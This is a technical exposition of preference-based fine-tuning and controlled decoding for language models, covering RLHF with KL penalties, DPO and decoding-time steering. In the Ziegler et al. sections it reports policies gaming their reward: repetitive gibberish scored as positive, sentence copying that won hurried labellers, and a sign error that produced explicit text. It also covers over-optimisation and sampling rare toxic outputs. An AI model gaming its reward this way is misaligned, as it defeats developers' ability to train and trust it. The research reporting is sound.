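In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied learning from human comparisons to pretrained language models, starting with controlled generation. Two of their four tasks were to continue a story, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description, and the other two were summarisation. The researchers took the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues, and tested the method with a sentiment classifier as the reward before collecting any human judgements.

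### A classifier as the reward

The policy read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and wrote 24 more. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to estimate p, the probability that a text is positive, and used the log odds as the reward:

r(x) = log(p/(1 − p))

A text with a p of 50% gets a reward of 0, and one with a p of 99% gets 4.6. Conditioning exactly on the attribute would require the reward β · log p, and the log odds favour the attribute more strongly. At β = 1, they multiply the base model's probabilities by the odds p/(1 − p) instead of by p. If p is 0.9 for praise and 0.1 for complaints, the log odds raise the share of praise in the soup example to 95%, compared with 69% for exact conditioning. Odds also have no upper limit, so a text with a p of 99.9% gets ten times the weight of one with 99%, though few readers would notice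 the difference between the two texts.

In some runs, PPO used the classifier's score directly as its reward. In others, a simulated person always chose the continuation with the higher score, and PPO used a reward model trained on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, sentiment rose nearly as high as when PPO used the classifier's score directly.

Because the reward was known, Ziegler and colleagues could also compare their policies with the theoretical optimum, p*. They estimated its reward by importance sampling from the base model, the method GDC uses to find its multipliers. After two million training continuations, PPO's reward was still well below this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate is practical only for small divergences, because the number of samples required grows roughly as exp(KL). A divergence of 10 requires about 22,000 continuations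 for each excerpt.

Without the KL penalty, the policy answered unrelated excerpts with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such text 99.97% positive. Ziegler and colleagues then replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus. The outputs varied more but were still gibberish. The theory predicts this, because maximising reward plus entropy is the same as using a KL penalty with a uniform base model, one that assigns every string the same probability. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10¹¹³ strings of 24 tokens, and almost none of them are English. *Sequence Tutor* had tested the likelihood part of the penalty without the entropy part. This experiment did the reverse, and it shows that the likelihood part keeps the text readable.

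### The same task with human judgements

For the main experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Paid labellers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one or, for the other task, the most "vividly descriptive" one. The reward model assumed that a person chooses continuation i with probability

exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

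which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to four.

The main policy used 5,000 of these choices, all between continuations from the base model. Labellers then compared it with other models on 1,024 new excerpts, with a majority of three people deciding each one:

| Compared with | Sentiment: main policy preferred | Description: main policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88% | 86% |
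| Policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Policy trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 choices, collected during training | 50% | 48% |

The second row matters most for controlled generation. A classifier trained on product reviews measures something different from what people mean by a happy continuation of a story. One sample from the classifier-trained policy reads "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." For the same excerpt, the policy trained on human choices produced "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back."

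The labels were noisy. For sentiment, two labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%, and two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. The same pool of labellers provided the training labels and judged the final models, so the results show that the policy learned what these labellers liked, but are weaker evidence about readers in general.

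### Fixing the divergence instead of β

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the base model, which made them hard to compare. For the story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target for KL(π‖π₀) and let the program adjust β:

e = (KL(π‖π₀) − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β rises when the policy's KL divergence from the original model is above its target and falls when it is below. Each step changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. The target was 10 for sentiment and 6 for description.

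Like GDC, this method replaces a penalty with a constraint. The developer chooses the divergence and the algorithm finds β, just as GDC finds the multiplier for the developer's chosen share of texts with an attribute. In the soup example, β would settle at 0.5 for a target of 0.47. A target of 3 would be too high, because the optimum's divergence is at most 1.61, when all of the output is praise. β would then shrink towards 0 and leave the policy with almost no penalty.

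For summarisation, Ziegler et al. kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that most recent implementations had dropped the adaptive β, and itself uses a fixed value of 0.05.

### Summaries, and a sign error

Each summarisation task used 60,000 labels. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source text even better. The policy had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, though it skipped greetings and other uninformative openings.

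Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers found 29 of 30 news summaries free of unsupported claims, against 6 of 30 from the base model. But they disagreed with the labellers about the human-written summaries, judging them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labellers in a hurry could pick whichever summary copied. A KL penalty offers little protection against this kind of error, because copied sentences are fluent and the base model already produces some of them.

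A programming mistake showed what the penalty does when the reward is wrong. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was a policy that sought low reward while staying close to natural language. In effect, the target became

π₀(x) · exp(−r(x)/β) / Z

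In the soup example at β = 0.5, this distribution has only 3% praise and is as grammatical as the base model. The KL penalty keeps text fluent whether the reward is good or bad, and bad text can be worse than gibberish when it is fluent. In the real run, the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving every labeller a way to stop a run.

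### From summaries to instructions

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the same penalised reward and concentrated on better labels and larger models. They collected comparisons in large batches and trained the labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries.

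They also checked whether a summary's log-probability under the supervised model predicts people's preferences. For pairs of summaries from the trained policy, it matched people's choices no more often than chance, while the learned reward matched them 62% of the time. Likelihood is useful for keeping text fluent, but not for judging the quality of fluent text.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the method to general instructions and added a term to the objective:

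E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀) + γ · E[log π(d)], with d drawn from the pretraining documents

The new term rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to ordinary documents. Apart from a constant, it equals −γ times the divergence from the distribution of those documents to the policy. The developers added it because training with PPO had lowered scores on public language benchmarks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the term made little difference to labellers' preferences. Labellers chose the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

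### What changes when the reward is learned

The formula for p* is the same whether the reward comes from a rule, a classifier or a model of human preferences, but a developer knows different things about each kind of reward.

The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, and it can differ between prompts because people compare only answers to the same prompt. This doesn't affect the target distributions, but it means that no fixed score marks an answer as good enough. For example, a reward of 3 may belong to the best of several poor answers. A classifier's output can be read as a probability, so a program can discard texts that score below 0.9.

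Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two texts' rewards is the log odds that people prefer one to the other. If people disagree about a hard choice, the fitted differences are small, and at a given β the target stays closer to the base model. Ziegler and colleagues removed this link by rescaling the reward to have a variance of 1 on the base model's texts. Rescaling makes β easier to compare between tasks, because β then sets the strength of the penalty relative to the usual spread of rewards. But it also gives a reward based on weak preferences the same weight as one based on strong preferences.

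The reward model has also seen only a limited set of texts. In the sentiment task the target divergence was 10, which is what restricting the base model to a set of texts that makes up one in 22,000 of its outputs would produce. The 5,000 choices covered at most 20,000 continuations, so on average less than one of them would come from such a set. The policy can therefore move into regions where the reward model has to extrapolate. For sentiment it evidently extrapolated well, since people still preferred the results. For summarisation, labellers preferred the policy whose labels partly covered its own recent outputs to the one whose labels covered only the base model's outputs, by 64% to 36% for Reddit posts and 65% to 35% for news.

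An exact rule, such as whether a text contains the word "Paris", gives the right answer for any string, so the KL penalty only has to protect fluency and variety. When the reward is learned, the penalty must also keep the policy where the reward model can be trusted, to prevent over-optimisation. A better reward model should therefore need a smaller penalty, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports some evidence of this. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.0325 improved results with its 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones.

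However, closeness to the base model is only a rough guide to where the reward is accurate. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits and tested whether the reward model preferred the edited version. When the edit shortened the summary, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The model was thus biased towards longer summaries even when the summaries were ordinary.

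The reward also depends on whose judgements are used to train the reward model. To test how well reward models predict the choices of new labellers, InstructGPT's developers divided their labellers into five groups and trained models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models captured more than individual tastes, but all the labellers were contractors hired for the same project, so the result may not extend to other people.

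### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF fits a reward to comparisons and then fits a policy to the reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which a group at Stanford introduced in 2023, combines these steps into one. It starts from the formula for the optimum,

p*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

and solves it for the reward:

r(x) = β · log[p*(x)/π₀(x)] + β · log Z

Z is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. In that difference, β · log Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

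P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(β · log[p*(x₁)/π₀(x₁)] − β · log[p*(x₂)/π₀(x₂)])

The formula now expresses people's preferences through the optimal policy, with no separate reward. DPO puts the policy π in place of p* and trains it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss is the average of

−log σ(β · log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

This is the loss of a reward model whose score for a text is β · log[π(x)/π₀(x)], called the implicit reward. Ordinary gradient descent can minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling texts from the policy.

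The soup example shows the cancellation in numbers. At β = 0.5, p* raises the probability of "The soup was good." from 0.15 to 0.49, so its implicit reward is 0.5 · log(0.49/0.15), or 0.59. "The soup was cold." falls from 0.50 to 0.22 and has an implicit reward of −0.41. Both implicit rewards are 0.41, or β · log Z, below the original rewards of 1 and 0. Their difference is still 1, so a person who follows the Bradley–Terry formula would prefer the praise 73% of the time under either pair of rewards.

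*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that the change of variables loses no generality. If the base model gives every text a positive probability, then for any reward, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has an implicit reward that matches it up to a constant for each prompt.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one. The step has a weight of

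β · σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of preferred)

At the start, the policy equals the base model, so all implicit rewards are 0 and σ is 0.5. Once the preferred text's implicit reward is higher by 3, σ is below 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. This weight is important because log-probabilities have no lower limit, and a method that simply lowers those of rejected texts can continue indefinitely. Direct Preference Optimization tested one such method, unlikelihood training, on Reddit posts, and the model filled its summaries with the word "when".

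### The reward–KL curve

*Direct Preference Optimization* first tests DPO on sentiment, as Ziegler et al. had done, and for the same reason: a classifier provides a reward that is known exactly. It plots each policy's expected reward against its divergence from the base model, KL(π‖π₀).

The best possible curve in such a plot consists of the optima p* for different values of β, and no policy can lie above it. The slope at each point is β, which falls as the divergence grows, so each further gain in reward requires more divergence than the last.

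A policy below the curve moves further from the base model than its reward requires. For example, a policy that produces only "The soup was cold." and "The soup was good.", each half the time, has a divergence of 0.60, although 0.22 would be enough for the same share of praise.

The plot can be used to compare controlled generation and RLHF, since a trained policy is a point on it whether its reward is a word list, a classifier or a model of human preferences. Papers on controlled generation usually report attribute accuracy and perplexity instead. Perplexity reflects only the likelihood part of the divergence and does not measure variety. A policy that always writes "The soup was good." has a lower perplexity than one that mixes the two praise sentences in the ratio 3 to 1, but its divergence, which the plot shows, is higher (1.90 compared with 1.61).

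Plotting reward against divergence has limits too. Estimating the divergence requires the policy's own probability for each text, which is easy to get for a fine-tuned model but often unavailable for methods that edit or reject text during decoding. The divergence of a whole text also tends to grow with its length, so the texts compared should be about equally long. Finally, the developer must trust the reward on the vertical axis. If the policy was trained on that same learned reward, over-optimisation will appear as an improvement.

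### The film-review experiment

The base model was GPT-2 large, further trained on IMDb film reviews. Its task was to complete a review positively, given the first 2 to 8 tokens. The researchers sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings, giving six pairs per opening and 150,000 in all. A sentiment classifier was used to label the more positive text in each pair. DPO trained the model directly on these labelled pairs. PPO used a reward model trained on them, and another version of PPO used the classifier itself.

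The experiment comprised 22 runs, including some with simpler methods. β ranged from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, the target divergence ranged from 3 to 12 for PPO, and each policy was evaluated after every 100 training steps. DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence, even compared with the PPO runs that used the true reward.

In that last result, PPO with the true reward fell short because training failed to reach the optimum, not because DPO has a better objective. The best possible curve depends only on the base model and the true reward, so it is the same for both methods. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar gap and closed most of it by training longer. The film-review experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise than the versions of PPO tested, including one with extra tuning, but weaker evidence about PPO in general.

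The comparisons were also unusually consistent, because the text with the higher classifier score always won, even when the two scores were almost equal. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that close choices can go either way. Under that formula, perfectly consistent choices imply an unlimited difference in reward, so β in these DPO runs isn't the weight of a KL penalty on the classifier's actual score. Plotting measured reward against measured divergence avoids this problem because β doesn't need to mean the same thing in both methods.

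Real preferences have no known reward to plot, so GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts instead. It chose DPO's summaries over the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The largest models in these tests had 6 billion parameters.

### Does DPO reach the same optimum?

The DPO loss of a policy equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward. So, in theory, the policy that optimises the penalised objective for the reward that best fits the comparisons also has the lowest DPO loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this to show that the two methods lead to the same policy when both use the same β, even if the people who made the comparisons have different preferences. Both methods then have the same flaws, which come from using a single reward that averages over those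 people.

The argument assumes that the comparisons determine the reward of every text. Suppose people only compare "The soup was cold." with "The soup was good." The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of these two sentences' probabilities, relative to the base model. Under p* at β = 0.5, "The soup was good." is 2.2 times as probable as "The soup was cold." A policy that gives 5% to "The soup was good.", 2.25% to "The soup was cold.", 90% to "The soup came late." and 2.75% to "The soup was a joy." has practically the same ratio and therefore practically the same loss. But less than 8% of its output is praise, which is less than half the base model's share, and even the preferred sentence is less probable than under the base model. In RLHF, the reward model scores all four sentences and the KL penalty applies to everything the policy writes, so this policy would do badly unless the reward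 model gave "The soup came late." a high score.

A different problem arises when all the labellers prefer the sentence about good soup to the one about cold soup. A reward difference of 10 fits their choices better than 5, and 20 fits better still, so the loss has no minimum. DPO therefore keeps lowering the probability of the rejected sentence towards 0, whatever the value of β. A separate reward model has the same tendency, but developers usually train it only briefly. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, used a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Brief training keeps the reward finite, so the KL penalty keeps its full effect.

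*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the equivalence holds only under an assumption that can fail. In its proof, another policy has a lower DPO loss than the optimum of the penalised objective, so the two methods converge to different policies. This is compatible with the result in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, because another policy can have a lower DPO loss than the optimum only if the optimum's reward isn't the best possible fit to the comparisons. That can happen because the reward model is too limited, its training stopped early, or no best fit exists, as with unanimous choices.

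Real networks can't represent every reward or every policy, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares how these limits affect RLHF and DPO. If the policy network can represent the optimal policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO still finds the optimal policy and RLHF may not. If the reward model is adequate but the policy network is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it selects the available policy with the highest penalised reward. DPO selects the one whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which can be a different policy. When both networks are too limited, either method can perform better, unless the available rewards and policies match one to one, in which case the methods perform equally.

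The amount of data also matters. The same paper considers a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, only k of which have any effect. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n. Training a separate reward model constrained to use few features can reduce the error to about k · log(d)/n. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, this is roughly 1,000/n against 69/n, ignoring constant factors. DPO needs more comparisons here because the policy it has to fit lacks the simple form of the true reward, even though both methods have the same optimum with unlimited data.

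## Steering token by token during decoding

Unlike RLHF and DPO, decoding-time control leaves the base model's weights unchanged. In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues used gradients to steer generation one token at a time. A transformer stores keys and values for the tokens so far, and its later predictions depend on the past only through this store. Before drawing each token, their method makes 3 to 10 small gradient updates to the store. The updates raise a classifier's log-probability of the desired attribute, while a KL term with a weight of 0.01 limits the divergence between the modified and unmodified next-token distributions. The method then mixes the two distributions by multiplying the modified probability to the power γ by the original one to the power 1 − γ, with γ between 0.8 and 0.95. The RLHF objective also combines a score with a KL term against the base model, but here both terms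 apply to a single token, and the classifier doesn't predict how the text will end.

### FUDGE

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to make that prediction. For an unfinished text s, or prefix, and a candidate next token t, Bayes' rule gives

p(t | s, a) ∝ π₀(t | s) · P(a | s, t)

The first factor is the base model's probability for the token. The second is the probability that the finished text will have attribute a if the base model writes the rest. The program multiplies the two for each candidate, rescales the products to add up to 1, and samples the next token from them. It needs only output probabilities from the base model, so it also works when the model's weights are unavailable.

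Suppose each soup sentence consists of two tokens from an artificial vocabulary. "The soup was cold." and "The soup was good." start with token 1, and the other two sentences start with token 2. The base model chooses token 1 with probability 0.65, and 23% of the texts that start with it are praise (0.15 out of 0.65), compared with 14% for token 2 (0.05 out of 0.35). FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by its share of praise, which gives 0.15 and 0.05, so it chooses token 1 with probability 0.75. The second token then always completes a sentence of praise, and the two praise sentences appear in the ratio 3 to 1. This is the base model's distribution restricted to praise, which a program could also get by generating whole texts and discarding the complaints.

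Steering can take far less computation than discarding whole drafts. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that reaching a target distribution may require at most doubling any single token's probability, but multiplying the probability of a whole text of H tokens by 2ᴴ. For 30 tokens, discarding would take about a billion drafts, and steering with exact probabilities roughly 60 token draws.

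Yang and Klein train the classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the full text. The same prefix can therefore appear with both labels, and the classifier learns how often texts that begin with it have the attribute. To save time during decoding, the classifier scores only the 200 most probable next tokens.

In the hardest test, GPT-2 was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line that rhymed, kept to iambic pentameter and ended a sentence. FUDGE trained three small classifiers, one for each requirement, on 10 million GPT-2 samples and added their log-probabilities to the base model's. It succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for both plain GPT-2 and the method of Dathathri and colleagues. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%, because the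 automatic checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes. In one successful line, which had to rhyme with "fear", FUDGE added "pretty" after the seventh syllable so that "clear" fell on the tenth. The control reduced fluency, raising perplexity from 44 to 71.

For topic control, human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% for the method of Dathathri and colleagues, and found FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent. Another method raised the probability of a list of topic words at every position. It often repeated the listed words, and raters scored its fluency at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for FUDGE.

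In translation from Spanish, the classifier was used to make informal speech more formal. It raised the average formality score only from 0.41 to 0.48, without changing translation accuracy. A separate rewriting model reached 0.97 but lost more than half of the translation score. Yang and Klein mention that scaling up the classifier's output could strengthen the control, but they avoid this because it departs from Bayes' rule. In the soup example, tripling the classifier's log-probabilities would raise the probability of token 1 to 0.89. The share of praise is already 100%, so this would only make "The soup was a joy." rarer.

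### The exact rule for a reward

The same reasoning works for any reward. Under the target distribution, a text has probability π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Adding up the probabilities of all texts that begin with the prefix s gives

p*(s) = π₀(s) · E[exp(r(x)/β) | s] / Z

where the expectation is over completions of s by the base model. Dividing the probability of the longer prefix by that of the shorter one gives the next-token rule:

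p*(t | s) = π₀(t | s) · E[exp(r(x)/β) | s, t] / E[exp(r(x)/β) | s]

It is convenient to write this with a prefix value,

V(s) = β · log E[exp(r(x)/β) | s]

so that

p*(t | s) = π₀(t | s) · exp((V(s, t) − V(s))/β)

As in G-learning, this is the product of a base-model probability and a learned factor. V(s) is the same for all candidate tokens, so a program only has to compare V(s, t). For a finished text, V is the reward. For the empty text, it is β · log Z, the maximum of the penalised objective. For a partial text, it is the highest expected reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve from that point on (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Q♯*).

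With the reward β · log P(a | x), the average of exp(r(x)/β) over completions is P(a | s, t), so the exact rule becomes FUDGE. For the 0-or-1 reward at β = 0.5, the average of exp(r/β) is 2.47 after token 1 and 1.91 after token 2, so the prefix values are 0.45 and 0.32. Token 1 has probability 0.706 under p*, the sum of the probabilities of "The soup was cold." and "The soup was good." A program with exact prefix values could therefore sample from the RLHF optimum without fine-tuning.

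### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derived a simpler rule from reinforcement learning. Their scorer estimates the expected reward of a prefix, E[r(x) | s], over completions by the base model. At each position, they look for the next-token distribution that maximises

λ · (gain in expected reward) − KL(π(· | s)‖π₀(· | s))

The solution is

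π(t | s) ∝ π₀(t | s) · exp(λ · E[r(x) | s, t])

With λ = 1/β, this is the exact rule with the expected reward in place of the prefix value V. For a 0-or-1 reward, all three methods need only p, the probability that the base model's completion will be praise, but they turn it into different factors:

| Method | Factor | Token 1 (p = 0.231) | Token 2 (p = 0.143) | Probability of token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
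| Base model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| FUDGE | p | 0.231 | 0.143 | 0.75 |
| Exact rule, β = 0.5 | 1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1) | 2.47 | 1.91 | 0.706 |
| Controlled Decoding, λ = 2 | exp(λ · p) | 1.59 | 1.33 | 0.689 |

Mudgal and colleagues remark that their objective is more restrictive than the one for whole texts. The difference comes from the expected reward, which is calculated as if the base model will write the rest of the text, although the program will steer the later tokens too. The exact value accounts for that steering. The per-token penalty doesn't cause the difference, because the penalties add up to the KL divergence of the whole text, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes for the case without discounting.

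At β = 0.5 this hardly matters, since Controlled Decoding produces 64.6% praise and p* produces 64.9%. As β approaches 0, however, the exact rule approaches FUDGE's 75% for token 1, while Controlled Decoding approaches 100% and writes only "The soup was good." The error is larger when high rewards are rare. Suppose the base model is equally likely to start with token A or token B. A always leads to a reward of 0.1, while B leads to a reward of 1 in 5% of completions and 0 in the rest. At β = 0.1, Controlled Decoding chooses A 62% of the time because A has the higher expected reward. The exact rule chooses A 0.2% of the time, because after B the program can steer almost every text to the reward of 1. The penalised reward is 0.32 for Controlled Decoding and 0.63 for the exact rule. Zhou and colleagues prove that in some simple problems, guidance by expected reward fails to maximise the reward,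 to stay close to the base model, or both.

The main theoretical result of Mudgal and colleagues is that, under certain conditions, a scorer trained in the manner of FUDGE solves the Controlled Decoding objective. They adapt FUDGE to general rewards by minimising the squared difference between the score of each prefix and the reward of the finished text. If the training texts are samples from the base model and the loss meets some technical conditions, gradient descent converges to the expected reward. This is because the score that minimises the squared error for a prefix is the average final reward of the texts that share it.

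The condition on the data matters in practice. Yang and Klein trained their poetry and topic classifiers on samples from GPT-2, but they trained their formality classifier on human-written sentences. The formality classifier therefore estimates how a person would continue the text, which may differ from how the base model would. The theorem also covers only the scorer. The original FUDGE multiplies by the probability p, and Controlled Decoding multiplies by exp(λ · p), so the two methods produce different texts even with the same perfect scorer.

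Mudgal and colleagues propose CD-Q, another way to train the scorer. The training target for a prefix is the average of the scorer's own values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only finished texts use the actual reward as the target. Training can use texts from any source, but it requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

### Results for Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, both as the base model and as the starting point for the scorer. They applied the scorer in two ways. The token-by-token method reweights the candidates for each next token by the formula above. The blockwise method draws several continuations of up to 32 tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. They compared both methods with PPO, DPO, IPO (a variant of DPO), and best-of-n, which generates n complete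 texts and keeps the one with the highest reward. They measured reward, or win rate against the base model, at a given divergence from that model.

| Goal | Token by token | In blocks, with CD-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | better than PPO, DPO and IPO | equal to best-of-n |
| Helpful and harmless replies | little improvement | much better than PPO and IPO, worse than best-of-n |
| Better summaries | not reported | better than IPO, worse than best-of-n |

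When the goal was longer text, choosing among six candidates per block gave nearly the same result as choosing among 50 finished texts. The reward was the logarithm of the number of tokens, so there was no reward model to over-optimise. The blockwise version of the FUDGE scorer did much worse on this task, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect this is because its predictions are noisier. Its length estimates on whole replies were less accurate than CD-Q's.

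The weaker results for helpfulness are probably also due to the scorers. Mudgal and colleagues tested how often each model could identify which of two finished replies people had preferred. On new data, the reward model was right 70.9% of the time, but the two prefix scorers were right only 62.9% and 63.1% of the time. A scorer that ranks finished replies poorly is unlikely to score unfinished ones any better. A larger PaLM 2 model, not people, judged the helpfulness and the summaries.

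Smaller blocks gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence, and the largest size tested, 32 tokens, gave the best results. With longer blocks, the output depends more on what the base model samples and less on how the scorer scores fragments. Longer blocks also delay the output, but a user still sees text after the first block, whereas best-of-n has to finish every candidate before showing any.

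The scorers also worked with base models they had not been trained for. Mudgal and colleagues moved the length scorer to PaLM 2-S and the helpfulness scorer to PaLM 2-XS, and both matched best-of-n there. In another test, steering towards helpfulness made the replies longer, so the researchers added a negative length score during decoding. This returned the replies to their normal length but made them somewhat less helpful. PPO or DPO would need a new training run for every such combination of rewards.

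### Errors in the prefix values

An easy way to get prefix values is to score unfinished texts with a reward model trained on finished ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this mismatch as common in decoding-time methods and mentions one remedy, training the reward model on comparisons of partial texts.

Even a scorer trained on prefixes can fail on the texts it helps produce. If all its training prefixes come from the base model, few of them resemble the unusual ones that steering leads to. Zhou and colleagues therefore generate the beginning of each training text with the steered policy, switch to the base model at a random point, and record the final reward. The completions still come from the base model, as the exact rule requires, but the prefixes are like those the scorer will evaluate during decoding.

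The scorer also learns to predict the whole distribution of final rewards instead of their average. This distribution gives E[exp(r/β)] for any β, so the same scorer works at every strength of control. Training directly on exp(r/β) would be harder when β is small, because a few high-reward completions would dominate the average. At β = 0.1, for example, a reward of 1 becomes a training target of about 22,000. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method reached higher accuracy than Controlled Decoding with a smaller divergence from the base model. In other mathematics experiments, a 1-billion-parameter scorer improved a 70-billion-parameter model.

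Small errors can still add up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three equally likely letters, one of which the finished text must not contain. Exact prefix values produce the two permitted letters equally often. Suppose the scorer rates every prefix that ends in one of the permitted letters 10% too high. That letter's probability rises from 50% to 52.4%, which would be hard to notice in a short text. Over 10,000 letters, however, it is expected to appear 238 more times than it should. This is nearly five times the standard deviation, so almost every text is recognisably different from the target.

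Their other example is a scorer that is always one token late. It gives every candidate the same value, so it can't guide the choice, but one step later its value shows whether the choice was good. Rohatgi and colleagues use this late information by backtracking. Their algorithm moves at random through the tree of unfinished texts, adding a token or deleting the last one with probabilities that depend on the scorer and the base model. If it runs long enough, it produces finished texts in the proportions given by p*, even though the intermediate values are imperfect. They prove that for a broad class of errors, accuracy no longer gets worse with length. In tests on bracket sequences and Python test cases, backtracking matched the target distribution better than simple steering.

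### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Another remedy is to write many texts in parallel and keep correcting their proportions. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapted a statistical method for this purpose. A "twist" ψ(s) is an estimate of E[exp(r(x)/β) | s], so it contains the same information as the prefix value V. The algorithm works as follows:

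1. Extend each of K unfinished texts by one token, drawn from some proposal distribution q, which can be the base model.
2. Give each text the weight [π₀(t | s)/q(t | s)] · [ψ(s, t)/ψ(s)].
3. Draw K texts from this set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising texts may be copied several times, and weak ones tend to disappear.
4. Repeat until the texts are complete. In the last weight, use the true value of exp(r(x)/β) in place of the twist.

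The last step corrects the earlier errors. Suppose we draw 1,000 texts for the soup sentences at β = 0.5, with the base model as the proposal and the Controlled Decoding factors, 1.59 and 1.33, as twists. After the first resampling, about 689 texts start with token 1, instead of the 706 that p* requires. The base model then adds the second tokens. Each text's final weight is exp(r/β) divided by its twist, which replaces the factor from the first step with one based on the true reward. In the weighted set, 70.6% of the texts start with token 1 and 64.9% are praise, exactly as under p*.

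The correction relies on enough texts. If a bad twist removes every promising prefix early on, later weights cannot restore any of them. With a single text, resampling has no effect because there are no others to compare it with.

A better proposal reduces the number of texts required. Zhao and colleagues recommend drawing each token in proportion to π₀(t | s) · ψ(s, t), which is the exact next-token rule with an estimate in place of the true value. To find rare bad outputs, they tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, targeting stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such stories by sampling from the base model can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Resampling with the base model as the proposal eventually produced nearly exact samples, but the better proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer texts. Resampling made no difference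 with the better proposal, because the twists had already steered the token choices towards the target.

The algorithm also estimates Z, by averaging the weights at each step and multiplying the averages together. Together with a related upper bound, which requires one exact sample from p*, this lets Zhao and colleagues measure how far any method is from the target. They compared steering, using only a single draw per text, with two fine-tuning methods, on toxic stories and on one-star product reviews:

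| Method | Stories: KL(π‖p*) | Stories: KL(p*‖π) | Reviews: KL(π‖p*) | Reviews: KL(p*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Steering, FUDGE twists | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning with DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

The contrastive twists are trained by raising ψ on prefixes of texts from the target and lowering it on prefixes that the current twists favour. Steering with them is about as accurate as fine-tuning, but steering with a classifier trained FUDGE's way is less accurate on the stories. How a scorer is trained can therefore matter more than the choice between steering and fine-tuning. On a third task, filling the gap between a given beginning and ending, fine-tuning with DPG came closest to the target in both directions (13.3 and 4.9, against 23.9 and 8.9 for the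 contrastive twists).

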